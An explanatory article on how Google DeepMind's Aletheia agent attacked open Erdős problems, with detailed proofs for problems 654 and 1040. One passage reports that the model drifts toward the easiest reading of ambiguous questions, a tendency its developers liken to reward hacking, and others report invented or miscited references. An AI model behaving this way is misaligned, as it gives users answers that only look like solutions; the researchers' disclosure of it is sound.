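# The four Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's Aletheia answered with new proofs

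## The Erdős problem list and the December 2025 Aletheia run

The Erdős problems are questions and conjectures posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), many of them in combinatorics and number theory. Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers with more than 500 co-authors, and for decades he included open questions in papers, letters and problem lists, sometimes offering cash for an answer. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched ErdosProblems.com, a website that collects and numbers these questions and tracks which have been solved. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on the 700 problems the site still listed as open.

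*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 answers from that run were correct and addressed the question Erdős had in mind. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in print or online. The answers to the other four, problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051, seem to be new. Problems 654 and 1040 each involve more than one question, and Aletheia correctly answered only one question in each. The team's own experts think none of the four answers would make a research paper by itself.

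### What "open" means on Bloom's site

When Feng and colleagues wrote, the database listed 1,179 problems and classed 483 of them (41%) as solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on 31 October 2025, so the number of open problems grew slightly before the Aletheia run, because Bloom kept adding more. By 17 October 2026, according to a snapshot in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, 576 of 1,221 problems had been resolved.

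Bloom chooses which problems to list. In the site's FAQ, he says he aims to include all of the interesting ones, and he calls this aim personal and subjective. A question qualifies if Erdős put it on a standalone problem list or offered money for it, but "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma usually does not. The site often uses Bloom's own wording where Erdős's was hard to follow or too long. Where Erdős's wording was ambiguous, Bloom worked out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine. This editing made the list usable, but it also added a step between what Erdős meant and the statement that a reader or an AI tries to prove.

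A problem labeled "open" on Erdős Problems may already have been solved. In a disclaimer beneath open problems, Bloom explains that the status reflects the owner's current belief and that there may be literature Bloom does not know about. The FAQ's answer to whether the statuses are up to date is "No", and it urges readers to do their own search before investing serious effort. Bubeck and colleagues define "open" as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

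One of those colleagues, Mehtaab Sawhney, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem, then eventually found a paper that had already solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify which of more than a thousand Erdős problems it solved. A 1961 paper answered problem 1043 in a brief side comment between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper in German. Many readers missed the comment, including the 1961 paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard database of mathematical reviews. Searching for the site's problem numbers doesn't turn up such papers, because Bloom assigned the numbers long after the papers appeared.

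OpenAI's model GPT-5 located the 1961 solution, along with published solutions to nine other problems on the open list. OpenAI's announcement of these finds in October 2025 drew a lot of attention to the site. It also showed that many of the site's status changes only record solutions that already existed. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some of which people had solved years earlier.

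Bloom wrote in February 2026 that whether a problem counts as "solved" is partly a matter of taste. He was replying to Huschenbeth (2026) in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a chat thread among people who write the problems in computer-checkable form. If somebody proves a statement for all large integers and only a finite computation remains, one editor may call the problem solved and another may not.

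The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's summary of its caveats, the problems also differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem that stayed open for fifty years may have had decades of effort behind it or almost none. So a correct answer to an "open" problem could be a real discovery or could repeat a forgotten remark, and checking the proof won't tell you which.

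### How Aletheia works

Aletheia, named after the Greek goddess of truth, is built on Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. An earlier version of Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Olympiad solutions run to a few pages and need only standard school-level theorems, while research questions can depend on any of a vast number of papers. Google DeepMind built Aletheia to handle that difference.

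*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a loop with three parts. A Generator writes a candidate solution, a Verifier checks it for errors, and a Reviser reworks it if it has faults and sends it back for another check. The loop stops when a candidate passes the Verifier or when the number of attempts reaches a limit that the developers set in advance. An agent that reaches the limit can return no solution. Each part makes several calls to the underlying Gemini model.

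The same model writes and checks the answers, but the developers made checking a separate step because they noticed that the model could catch mistakes it had missed while writing if it saw the finished answer without the long chain of reasoning behind it. They speculate that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look more probable to the model than it should.

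The whole loop uses ordinary mathematical prose. Some earlier Google systems, such as AlphaProof, work in a formal language instead, and many recent AI proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean would have removed most doubts about correctness, but only a tiny share of the research literature exists in Lean, so an agent confined to it could not cite most published theorems. A Lean proof also certifies only the statement as entered, which may differ from what Erdős meant. Because Aletheia works in prose, its Verifier is a language model, which can pass a bad proof.

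Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the model often cited papers that do not exist. Internet access alone did not fix this, but extensive training in the use of Google Search and web browsing largely eliminated the invented titles and authors. The errors that remained were harder to spot. In one output, Aletheia credited a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain the result. A person checking such an answer has to read the cited paper.

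To measure what the loop adds, the developers later gave the same 13 problems to Deep Think without it. Deep Think used the same base model and about twice as much compute per problem. It solved eight, including three of the four with new answers (652, 654 and 1051) but not 1040. The comparison favors Aletheia because all 13 were problems it had already solved, and nobody tested the two on problems that Deep Think might have solved and Aletheia missed. Still, the base model could produce most of the new mathematics without the loop. A good part of Aletheia's contribution was narrowing 700 answers down to a number that people could read.

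### From 700 prompts to 13 answers

The run used a November 2025 version of Gemini 3. Aletheia received each of the 700 problems as a prompt. For 212 of them, it returned an answer that it rated as potentially correct. Feng and colleagues did not evaluate the other 488. They explain that they could not have evaluated output on every problem, because few people can judge such proofs and each judgement takes an expert a long time. As a result, there is no estimate of how many sound proofs the AI filter rejected.

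Mathematicians on the team then took over. Most were not specialists in the areas they were reading, and they put speed ahead of precision in the first pass. They accepted that some quick judgements would be wrong in order to leave a manageable number of candidates for a smaller group of domain experts. By 21 December this pass was essentially complete, and 27 candidates remained. The experts studied these closely, and when they found a proof correct but possibly not new, they asked outside specialists.

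The 27 answers were a working shortlist, while the final tally covers all 212. The team marked 12 answers as ambiguous, for instance because the question itself was open-ended, and graded the other 200 as right or wrong. Of these 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, meaning that their arguments were valid under some possible reading of the problem. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question that Erdős meant to ask. Since the shortlist had only 27 answers, at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones were not on it.

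The Verifier had passed all 200 answers as potentially correct, but more than two thirds were wrong. Aletheia did far better on a set of PhD-level exercises, where it answered fewer than 60% of the questions but got more than 82% of those right. Part of the difference is due to the model, since the exercises ran on a stronger version of Gemini from January 2026. Another part is probably that true solutions are rarer on a list of open problems, which can make a checker that is quite useful on exercises look poor. If, for illustration, 650 of the 700 open problems were out of reach and the Verifier let through one bad proof in five, it would pass 130 bad proofs for those problems and at most 50 good ones for the rest.

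To the team's surprise, the longest and hardest step was the last one, finding out whether a correct proof was already in the literature and whether it addressed the intended problem. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published the failures alongside the successes. They observe that reports of AI speeding up science often give only the cases where it beat a human to a result, and omit the hours that people spend checking wrong proofs, hunting for subtle errors and searching for earlier authors. The yield of this run was just under 2% of all 700 prompts, and most of that was mathematics already known.

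### Fifty correct answers to the wrong question

Of the 63 answers, the 50 not among the 13 were logically sound but had almost no content. In each, Aletheia's reading of the problem missed Erdős's point, and the solution was often trivial under that reading.

Most of the time the trouble lay in definitions. Bloom's site lays down conventions for its technical terms, and nobody had given those conventions to Aletheia. Mathematicians reuse words and symbols freely, so a problem without its conventions can have two legitimate meanings. "Convolution" is one example that caused confusion. It names a way to combine two functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers, and there are two common versions:

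$$\sum_{a+b=n} f(a)\,g(b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{ab=n} f(a)\,g(b).$$

Additive convolution sums over pairs of numbers that add up to $n$, while Dirichlet convolution sums over pairs whose product is $n$. Replacing one with the other can turn a hard question into a different and much easier one, and a verifier would find no error in a correct proof of the easier question.

Missing definitions explain how a misreading was possible, but not quite why so many of the correct answers were misreadings. In the paper on Aletheia's design, Feng and colleagues report that whenever a question is ambiguous, the model tends toward the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even one that a human expert would dismiss at once. They compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of a goal but misses its purpose. The filtering must have made the problem worse, because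 most attempts at the intended, hard version of a problem end in flawed proofs, while attempts at an accidental easy version end in valid ones. Even if misreadings had been rare among the 700 attempts, they would have made up a larger share of the answers that survived.

Sometimes the problem as stated was too easy because of a mistake on the website or in Erdős's own writing. The case Feng and colleagues document at length is Problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs (networks of points and links). The question is whether a graph can need exactly $\aleph_1$ colours, the smallest uncountable infinity, to give linked points different colours, while for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, every large finite piece with $n$ points still contains more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points with no links among them. Aletheia correctly derived the answer "yes" from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published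 in 2020, and the problem was not trivial. Outside experts then pointed out that the statement omitted the condition that the graph have only $\aleph_1$ points in total. Bloom had copied the problem faithfully from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it, although Erdős had given it correctly in two other papers.

No formal proof checker would have caught this, because the statement was well formed. Catching it required people who knew the subject well enough to find the question odd. The team plans to propose revised wording for the problems behind the 50 answers, so the failed part of the run may improve the list.

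### The four categories

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 remaining answers by how much of the problem Aletheia settled and whether someone else had settled it first. In an *autonomous resolution*, Aletheia gave the first known correct solution to a problem. In a *partial AI solution*, it gave the first known correct answer to one question in a problem that has several. In an *independent rediscovery*, it gave a correct proof, but people later found an earlier human solution. The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for these rediscoveries to make sure that it had not opened the earlier solution during the run, though this search cannot rule out that the model learned the argument in training. In a *literature identification*, Aletheia pointed to a published solution that the site had missed.

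The table gives all 13 problem numbers, with the four seemingly new results in bold.

| Category | What Aletheia supplied | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | First known correct solution | **652**, **1051** |
| Partial AI solution | First known correct answer to one part | **654**, **1040** |
| Independent rediscovery | A correct proof, with an earlier human solution that came to light later | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
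| Literature identification | A reference to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

"First known" in the top two rows means that nobody has yet found an earlier solution. The number of new results was as high as nine before further searching reduced it to four. The categories do not rank the problems by difficulty. Problem 652 counts as a full resolution although its solution follows at once from published theorems. Aletheia fully answered Problem 654 as worded on Bloom's site, but the result counts as partial because Erdős had elsewhere asked a version with an extra condition, and Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong.

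## Problem 654: distances among points with no four on a circle

Problem 654 concerns sets of $n$ points in the plane with no four on a common circle. Each point has at most $n-1$ distinct distances to the other points, and fewer if some of those distances are equal. The question is whether every such set must contain a point with at least $(1-o(1))n$ distinct distances, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. This would mean that every large set has a point whose number of distinct distances is close to the maximum.

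Without the condition on circles, the answer would be no. In a large square grid of $n$ points, distances repeat so often that the number of distinct distances from each point is a tiny fraction of $n$. But the four corners of any rectangle lie on a circle, so the condition excludes grids. It also means that each distance from a point $x$ occurs at most three times, because four points at the same distance from $x$ would lie on a circle centered at $x$. So $x$ has at least $(n-1)/3$ distinct distances to the other points.

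So every point has at least about a third of the maximum number of distinct distances, and Erdős asked whether some point must have nearly the maximum. He posed the question in *Some of my favourite unsolved problems* (1997), where, as Feng and colleagues point out, he conceded that it was "perhaps too optimistic". Aletheia showed that it was, by finding arbitrarily large sets in which every point has fewer than $\tfrac34 n$ distinct distances.

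### The counterexample

All the points are on the two coordinate axes. For a given whole number $m$, the exponents $j$ and $k$ each range over $10, 11, \dots, m+9$. The vertical axis has the points $(0, 3^k)$ and $(0, -3^k)$ for each $k$, and the horizontal axis has $(2^j, 0)$ and $(-2^j, 0)$ for each $j$. Each axis has $2m$ points, for a total of $n = 4m$.

To see that no four of them lie on a circle, start from the fact that a circle meets a straight line at most twice. A circle through four of the points would have to pass through exactly two on each axis, say $(0,y_1)$, $(0,y_2)$, $(x_1,0)$ and $(x_2,0)$. Every circle has an equation of the form

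$$x^2 + y^2 + ax + by + c = 0.$$

Setting $x = 0$ leaves $y^2 + by + c = 0$, whose two solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$ multiply to $c$. Setting $y = 0$ leaves $x^2 + ax + c = 0$, whose solutions $x_1$ and $x_2$ also multiply to $c$. Hence

$$y_1 y_2 = x_1 x_2.$$

This is a case of the power of a point theorem, which Aletheia cited at this step. Ignoring signs, the left side is a product of two powers of 3 and the right side is a product of two powers of 2. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, so a power of 3 can equal a power of 2 only if both are 1. The exponents add up to at least 20 on each side, so the two products cannot be equal and the circle does not exist.

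Now count the distances from a point on the vertical axis, say $(0, Y)$. The points $(2^j, 0)$ and $(-2^j, 0)$ are mirror images in that axis, so both are at distance $\sqrt{Y^2 + 4^j}$. The $2m$ points on the horizontal axis therefore give only $m$ distances. The other $2m-1$ points on the vertical axis give at most $2m-1$ more. The total is at most

$$m + (2m-1) = 3m-1 = \tfrac34 n - 1.$$

The same count works for a point on the horizontal axis, with the roles of the axes exchanged.

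For $m = 10$, the exponents run from 10 to 19 and the set has 40 points. In absolute value, the vertical coordinates range from 59,049 to 1,162,261,467 and the horizontal ones from 1,024 to 524,288, each with both signs. For any point, the 20 points on the other axis form 10 mirror pairs and give 10 distances, while the 19 others on its own axis give at most 19. So no point has more than 29 distinct distances to the others.

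Erdős's question is about what happens as $n$ grows, so one set of 40 points would not refute it. But the construction works for every $m$, and the fraction stays below three quarters however large the set gets. In the construction, $n$ is always a multiple of 4. Deleting up to three points gives a set of any other size, and deleting points cannot create a new distance or put four points on a circle.

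### The lemma that the bound does not need

Aletheia's proof is longer than this because it includes a lemma that the distance between two points on the same axis is always a whole number, while the distance between points on different axes is always irrational. The first half is immediate, since all the coordinates are whole numbers. The second half takes up much of the proof.

Suppose that the distance $z$ between $(0, 3^k)$ and $(2^j, 0)$ were a whole number. Then $z^2 = 3^{2k} + 2^{2j}$, which rearranges to

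$$(z - 3^k)(z + 3^k) = 2^{2j}.$$

Both factors must be powers of 2. They differ by $2 \cdot 3^k$, which is twice an odd number, and this forces the smaller factor to be 2. Writing the larger as $2^b$ gives $3^k = 2^{b-1} - 1$. The right side is divisible by 3 only when $b-1$ is even, so put $b - 1 = 2t$ and factor again:

$$3^k = (2^t - 1)(2^t + 1).$$

Now two powers of 3 differ by 2, and the only such pair is 1 and 3. So $t = 1$, $k = 1$ and $j = 2$, which gives the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. The exponents in the construction start at 10, so this triangle never appears. The square root of a whole number is either whole or irrational, so the lemma follows.

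Aletheia then proved the same fact again, starting from a point on the horizontal axis and factoring into powers of 3. This second proof was unnecessary because the distance between two points is the same from either end.

The lemma as a whole is also unnecessary for the bound. Aletheia used it to conclude that a point's total equals the number of distances along its own axis plus the number of distances to the other axis. An upper bound only requires that the total be at most this sum. Any overlap between the two groups would reduce the number of distinct distances and make the counterexample stronger. Without the lemma, the exponents can start at 1 instead of 10, since the argument about circles still works.

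The lemma does help with the exact count. A point may be equally far from two others on its own axis. For example, $3^{10}$ is $118{,}098$ away from both $-3^{10}$ and $3^{11}$. In the set of 40 points, this happens once for 34 points and never for the other six. Since the lemma rules out equal distances to points on different axes, those 34 points have exactly 28 distinct distances each, and the other six have exactly 29.

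The entry for Problem 654 on Bloom's site records that Erdős and the geometer János Pach thought the $(1-o(1))n$ bound holds if every circle centered at a point of the set passes through at most two of the others. In Aletheia's set, a circle centered at one of the points meets each axis at most twice. By the lemma, it cannot pass through points of the set on both axes, because its radius would have to be both a whole number and irrational. So each such circle passes through at most two other points, and the example refutes this suggestion too, unless Erdős and Pach meant it only for sets with no three points on a line.

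### Adding the condition that no three points lie on a line

Feng and colleagues call the result partial because of that extra condition. Erdős had earlier asked about points in *general position*, with no three on a line and no four on a circle. Aletheia's example is far from meeting the condition on lines, since half of its points are on one line and the other half on another.

The earlier version appears in Erdős's *Some combinatorial and metric problems in geometry*, a paper from a 1985 conference, published in 1987. Erdős considered the point with the most distinct distances to the others in a set of $n$ points in general position. He asked whether this point always has more than $(1+c)n/3$ distinct distances for some fixed $c > 0$, which would beat the trivial bound by a fixed proportion, and he was sure that it does. He also asked whether there are sets in which even this point has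 fewer than $(1-c)n$. He found it "rather frustrating" to have made no progress on either question.

Aletheia's example answers the second question, with $c = \tfrac14$, for the version without the condition on lines. Erdős may have dropped that condition by accident in 1997, as happened with the misstated Problem 75, but a deliberate change is more likely because he had already speculated in the 1987 paper that the $(1+c)n/3$ bound might hold with only the condition on circles. Either way, the "frustrating" attempts that Erdős described were at a harder problem than the one Aletheia solved, so they are poor evidence that anyone had tried hard and failed to solve the 1997 version.

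Aletheia's output also mentioned the extra condition, but Feng and colleagues left its incorrect answer for that case out of their paper.

Moving the points slightly off the axes will not turn the correct example into one for general position. Two points $a$ and $b$ are equally far from a third exactly when the third lies on the perpendicular bisector of $ab$, the line that cuts the segment in half at a right angle. In Aletheia's set, the vertical axis is the bisector of every mirror pair on the horizontal axis, so each of those pairs produces a repeated distance for all $2m$ points on the vertical axis. The $\tfrac34 n$ bound uses only the repetitions from the $n/2$ mirror pairs on the two axes. If no three points lie on a line, a bisector contains at most two points of the set, so each pair can produce a repeated distance for at most two other points. For every point to lose a quarter of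 its distances, roughly a quarter of all pairs would need another point on their bisector.

Some sets do have that much repetition. Nivasch, Pach and colleagues (2012), in *The number of distinct distances from a vertex of a convex polygon*, note that a regular polygon with $n$ corners has no three of them on a line, yet each corner has only $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ distinct distances ($n/2$ rounded down) to the others. But all the corners lie on one circle. So a set that meets only the condition on circles can have fewer than $\tfrac34 n$ distinct distances from every point, and one that meets only the condition on lines can have about $\tfrac12 n$.

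### How far the bounds have moved

For the 1997 wording, the best constant is between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac34$. In January 2026 the entry on Bloom's site still gave only the trivial lower bound. A better arrangement of points on two lines might lower the upper bound of $\tfrac34$, but not below $\tfrac12$, because one of the lines must contain at least half the points, and the outermost point on that line is at a different distance from each of the others on it.

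In general position, the two conditions give the same lower bound by different routes. The mathematician Endre Szemerédi found an argument that uses only the condition on lines, and Nivasch and colleagues set it out. It counts isosceles triangles in two ways. Each pair of points is the base of at most two such triangles, because at most two points lie on its bisector, so there are at most $n(n-1)$ in total (an equilateral triangle counts three times). Now suppose that every point has at most $k$ distinct distances. The other $n-1$ points then lie on at most $k$ circles around it, and any two on the same circle form an isosceles triangle with the center. The number of these triangles is smallest when the points are divided evenly among the circles, so

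$$n \cdot k \binom{(n-1)/k}{2} \le n(n-1),$$

which simplifies to $k \ge (n-1)/3$.

Combining the two conditions does not improve this count. If every circle centered at a point of the set and passing through any others contained exactly three of them, each point would have $(n-1)/3$ distances, and the set would have exactly $n(n-1)$ isosceles triangles, the most that the condition on lines allows. Proving Erdős's $(1+c)n/3$ would require showing that a set in general position always falls short of that maximum by a fixed proportion.

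Adrian Dumitrescu proved in 2006 that the corners of a convex polygon form at most $\tfrac{11}{12}n^2$ isosceles triangles. This guarantees a corner with about $\tfrac{13}{36}n$ distinct distances to the others, improving on the trivial bound of $\tfrac{12}{36}n$. Nivasch and colleagues raised the constant by a further $1/22{,}701$. Their proof depends on the order of the points around the polygon, so it does not carry over to sets with points in the interior.

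The latest progress concerns an easier quantity, the number of different distances in the whole set. Ágoston and Bhowmick (2026), in *A refinement of Szemerédi's distinct-distance bound for points in general position*, worked with ChatGPT to show that $n \ge 4$ points with no three on a line determine at least $\lfloor n/3 \rfloor + 1$ distances. Their "general position" allows four points on a circle. Their bound is one more than Szemerédi's when $n$ leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 3, and equal to it otherwise. They add that a later preprint by Bhowmick, *A linear improvement of Szemerédi's n/3 bound for distinct distances*, improves the bound substantially further. A lower bound for the whole set does not by itself give one for any single point, since different points can contribute different distances to the total.

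## Problem 1040: the area where a polynomial is small

Problem 1040 concerns polynomials of the form

$$f(z) = (z-z_1)(z-z_2)\cdots(z-z_n),$$

where $z$ is a complex number, or equivalently a point in the plane. The points $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the roots, and the polynomial is *monic*, meaning that the coefficient of $z^n$ is 1. The absolute value $|f(z)|$ is the product of the distances from $z$ to the roots, with a repeated root counted each time. This product is small near the roots and large far away, so the points where $|f(z)| < 1$ form a bounded region around the roots. The problem is about how small the area of that region can be.

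With a single root, the region is a disc of radius 1, with area $\pi$. George Pólya proved in 1928 that no monic polynomial gives a larger area. Moving the roots apart shrinks the region, because a point close to one root is then far from the others. If the roots can be anywhere, the area can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the question is only interesting if the roots must lie in a fixed set. For a closed infinite set $F$ in the plane, let $\mu(F)$ be the infimum of the area over all monic polynomials, of any degree, with all their roots in $F$. Every such polynomial gives a positive area, so $\mu(F) = 0$ means that the area can be made arbitrarily small by choosing suitable roots in $F$.

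In *Metric properties of polynomials* (1958), Erdős, Herzog and Piranian asked whether the transfinite diameter of $F$, a measure of its size, determines $\mu(F)$, and whether $\mu(F)$ is zero whenever the transfinite diameter is at least 1. Aletheia correctly showed that the transfinite diameter does not determine $\mu(F)$. Its argument about zero area was wrong, so the result counts as partial. A proof from September 2026, found with a different AI model, shows that the answer to the second question is yes.

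### Transfinite diameter

The ordinary diameter of a set is the largest distance between two of its points. The transfinite diameter uses many points instead of two. Following the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Transfinite diameter*, choose $n$ points in $F$ so that the product of the distances between all pairs is as large as possible, and take the geometric mean of those distances:

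$$d_n(F) = \max_{w_1,\dots,w_n \in F}\ \Bigl(\prod_{j<k} |w_j - w_k|\Bigr)^{2/(n(n-1))}.$$

For $n = 2$ this is the ordinary diameter. As $n$ grows, $d_n(F)$ decreases toward a limit, which is the transfinite diameter.

On a circle of radius 1, the best choice is $n$ equally spaced points. The product of their distances is $n^{n/2}$, so $d_n = n^{1/(n-1)}$. This is 2 for two points, about 1.73 for three, 1.29 for ten and 1.05 for a hundred, and the limit is 1. The filled disc also has transfinite diameter 1, because its best points all lie on the edge. A disc of radius $r$ has transfinite diameter $r$. The transfinite diameter of a line segment is a quarter of its length, so it is 1 for the segment from $-2$ to $2$. For closed bounded sets, the transfinite diameter equals the *logarithmic capacity*, the term most later papers on the problem use.

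The value 1 is a threshold. If $F$ has transfinite diameter below 1, Erdős and colleagues proved, there is a radius $\rho > 0$ such that the region of every allowed polynomial contains a disc of radius $\rho$. So $\mu(F)$ is positive. Their proof starts from the fact that such an $F$ contains finitely many points $t_1, \dots, t_N$ with

$$|z - t_1|\,|z - t_2| \cdots |z - t_N| < 1 \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } F.$$

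The inequality still holds if each $t_j$ moves by at most some small distance $\rho$. For any polynomial $f$ with its roots in $F$, let $s_j$ be a point where $|f|$ is largest on the disc of radius $\rho$ around $t_j$. Then $|f(s_1)| \cdots |f(s_N)|$ is the product of the distances from every root to every $s_j$. For each root, the product of its distances to the $s_j$ is less than 1, so the whole product is less than 1. At least one $|f(s_j)|$ is therefore less than 1, and since $|f|$ is largest at $s_j$ on its disc, $|f| < 1$ throughout that disc.

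They knew that $\mu(F) = 0$ if $F is a disc or a line segment with transfinite diameter 1 or more. Erdős had earlier stated that $\mu(F) > 0$ for the disc of radius 1, relying on an unpublished argument by Erőd that turned out to be wrong.

For every $d \ge 1$, there is a disc with transfinite diameter $d$, and its $\mu$ is zero. So if the transfinite diameter determined $\mu(F)$, every set with transfinite diameter at least 1 would have $\mu(F) = 0$. Aletheia's counterexample rules out this argument but does not answer the zero-area question.

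### Two sets with the same transfinite diameter

Aletheia compared two sets. The smaller one is

$$F_1 = \{0\} \cup \{1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots\}.$$

All its points are between 0 and 1. Consider the disc of radius $\tfrac12$ centered at $\tfrac12$. A point $z$ inside it is less than $\tfrac12$ from the center, and every root $x$ in $F_1$ is at most $\tfrac12$ from the center, so $|z - x| < 1$. Then $|f(z)|$ is a product of numbers below 1, whatever roots the polynomial has and however many. So the region always contains the disc, and

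$$\mu(F_1) \ge \frac{\pi}{4} \approx 0.785.$$

A slightly larger shape gives a better bound, though the proof doesn't need it. The points less than 1 from both 0 and 1 form a lens of area $\tfrac{2\pi}{3} - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}$, about 1.23, and each of them is also less than 1 from every point between 0 and 1.

The other set adds a copy of $F_1$ shifted by a number $R > 4$:

$$F_2 = F_1 \cup \{R,\ R+1,\ R+\tfrac12,\ R+\tfrac13, \dots\}.$$

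Since 0 and $R$ belong to $F_2$, the polynomial $Q(z) = z(z-R)$ is allowed. Near 0 the factor $|z-R|$ is about $R$, so $|Q(z)| < 1$ only when $|z|$ is less than about $1/R$. The same happens near $R$. The region should therefore look like two small discs with a total area of about $2\pi/R^2$.

To turn this estimate into a bound, complete the square:

$$z(z-R) = \left(z - \tfrac{R}{2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{R^2}{4}.$$

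Put $u = (z - R/2)^2$. The condition $|Q(z)| < 1$ becomes $|u - R^2/4| < 1$, which describes a disc of radius 1 in the $u$-plane. Each $u$ in this disc comes from two values of $z$, namely $R/2 \pm \sqrt{u}$. Going from $u$ back to $z$ multiplies small areas by $|dz/du|^2 = 1/(4|u|)$, and the two values of $z$ together give $1/(2|u|)$. Every point of the disc satisfies $|u| \ge R^2/4 - 1$, and the disc has area $\pi$, so

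$$\text{area} \le \pi \cdot \frac{1}{2(R^2/4 - 1)} = \frac{2\pi}{R^2 - 4}.$$

The bound is $2\pi/21$, about 0.30, for $R = 5$ and $2\pi/96$, about 0.07, for $R = 10$. Both are well below the 0.785 that $F_1$ guarantees. Aletheia's proof uses a "sufficiently large" $R$, but every $R > 4$ works, because the bound at $R = 4$ is $\pi/6$, about 0.52.

For any fixed $R$, $\mu(F_2)$ is positive, by the 1958 theorem about sets with transfinite diameter below 1. As $R$ grows, $\mu(F_2)$ gets arbitrarily close to zero. So sets of transfinite diameter zero give infinitely many different values of $\mu$.

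### Why both diameters are zero

The comparison works only if $F_1$ and $F_2$ have the same transfinite diameter. Aletheia's answer included the claim that every countable compact set (a closed bounded set whose points can be listed in a sequence) has transfinite diameter zero, but no proof or citation for it. Feng and colleagues justified the claim in a footnote by citing a corollary in Thomas Ransford's textbook on potential theory, and added that the claim is easy to check for these two sets.

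Only 99 points of $F_1$, from $1$ down to $\tfrac{1}{99}$, are more than $\tfrac{1}{100}$ away from 0. The rest are all within $\tfrac{1}{100}$ of one another. If you choose a large number of points from $F_1$, at most 99 are outside this cluster, so nearly all the pairs are at most $\tfrac{1}{100}$ apart. The remaining pairs are at most 1 apart. The geometric mean of the distances therefore has a limit of at most $\tfrac{1}{100}$. The same argument works for any $\delta > 0$ in place of $\tfrac{1}{100}$, so the limit is zero.

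$F_2$ has two clusters, one at 0 and one at $R$. However you divide a large number of points between them, at least about half of the pairs have both points in the same cluster, at most $\delta$ apart. The other pairs are at most $R + 1$ apart. The limit of the geometric mean is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta(R+1)}$, which also goes to zero with $\delta$.

So the gap between the clusters hardly affects the transfinite diameter, which averages over many points that are close together. But a polynomial can have just two roots, placed far apart. Aletheia did not need the second cluster, because adding the single point $R$ to $F_1$ would have allowed the same polynomial.

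Transfinite diameter zero is an extreme case, and one might wonder whether the counterexample depends on it. Ghosh and Ramachandran (2026), in *A note on the Erdős minimal area problem*, credit the AI-assisted example and then give a pair of sets for every transfinite diameter $t$ between 0 and 1. One is a disc of radius $t$, for which $\mu$ is positive. The other consists of two short intervals, $[j, j+\varepsilon]$ and $[-j-\varepsilon, -j]$, with transfinite diameter

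$$\tfrac12\sqrt{(2j+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon}.$$

For any $j \ge 2$, they choose $\varepsilon$ so that this equals $t$. With $t = 0.9$ and $j = 10$, each interval is about 0.16 long. A polynomial with its roots at $j$ and $-j$ then gives an area of at most $2\pi/j$, which becomes as small as one likes as $j$ grows. Aletheia's proof uses the same idea of two roots far apart, but with countable sets instead of uncountable ones.

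### The wrong argument about zero area

Erdős and his co-authors asked the zero-area question about every closed infinite set, but Aletheia relied on a theorem that covers only some of them. In *On the area of polynomial lemniscates* (2025), Krishnapur, Lundberg and Ramachandran proved that $\mu(F) = 0$ if $F$ has transfinite diameter exactly 1 and is the closure of a bounded open set with a $C^2$ boundary, one whose curvature varies continuously. (A lemniscate is the curve where $|f(z)| = 1$ or, for many authors, the region inside it.) These conditions allow a disc but exclude a solid square, because of its corners, as well as fractals and sets of scattered pieces with no interior.

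The paper's abstract may have contributed to the mistake. It describes the result for "a compact set K of unit capacity" and calls it an affirmative answer to the 1958 question, without mentioning the smoothness condition, which appears in the introduction and the theorem. Aletheia's Verifier passed the answer anyway, and Feng and colleagues left this part out of the published solution.

### The answer for every set

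If $F$ is unbounded, then $\mu(F) = 0$. This is easy to prove, and Aletheia's own calculation almost does so. An unbounded set contains pairs of points arbitrarily far apart, and a polynomial with its two roots at such a pair is small only on a region of tiny area. The zero-area question therefore remains only for bounded sets.

Ghosh and Ramachandran settled the problem for every bounded set with transfinite diameter $d$ greater than 1. They placed the $n$ roots at the points that maximize the product of pairwise distances. At each root, $|f'|$ is then at least $d^{\,n-1}$, so $|f|$ rises steeply from zero and the part of the region around that root is roughly $d^{-n}$ wide. There are at most $n$ such parts, so the total area shrinks roughly as $d^{-2n}$. They also proved that no other choice of roots makes the area shrink at a faster exponential rate. For $d = 2$, each additional root cuts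 the smallest possible area to about a quarter.

At transfinite diameter exactly 1, this choice of roots can fail. For the disc of radius 1, it gives the polynomial $z^n - 1$. Well inside the disc, $z^n$ is almost zero, so $|z^n - 1|$ is slightly below 1 on half of the disc and slightly above 1 on the other half. The area where it is below 1 stays near $\pi/2$ however large $n$ is. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Ghosh and Ramachandran still listed general sets of transfinite diameter 1 as open.

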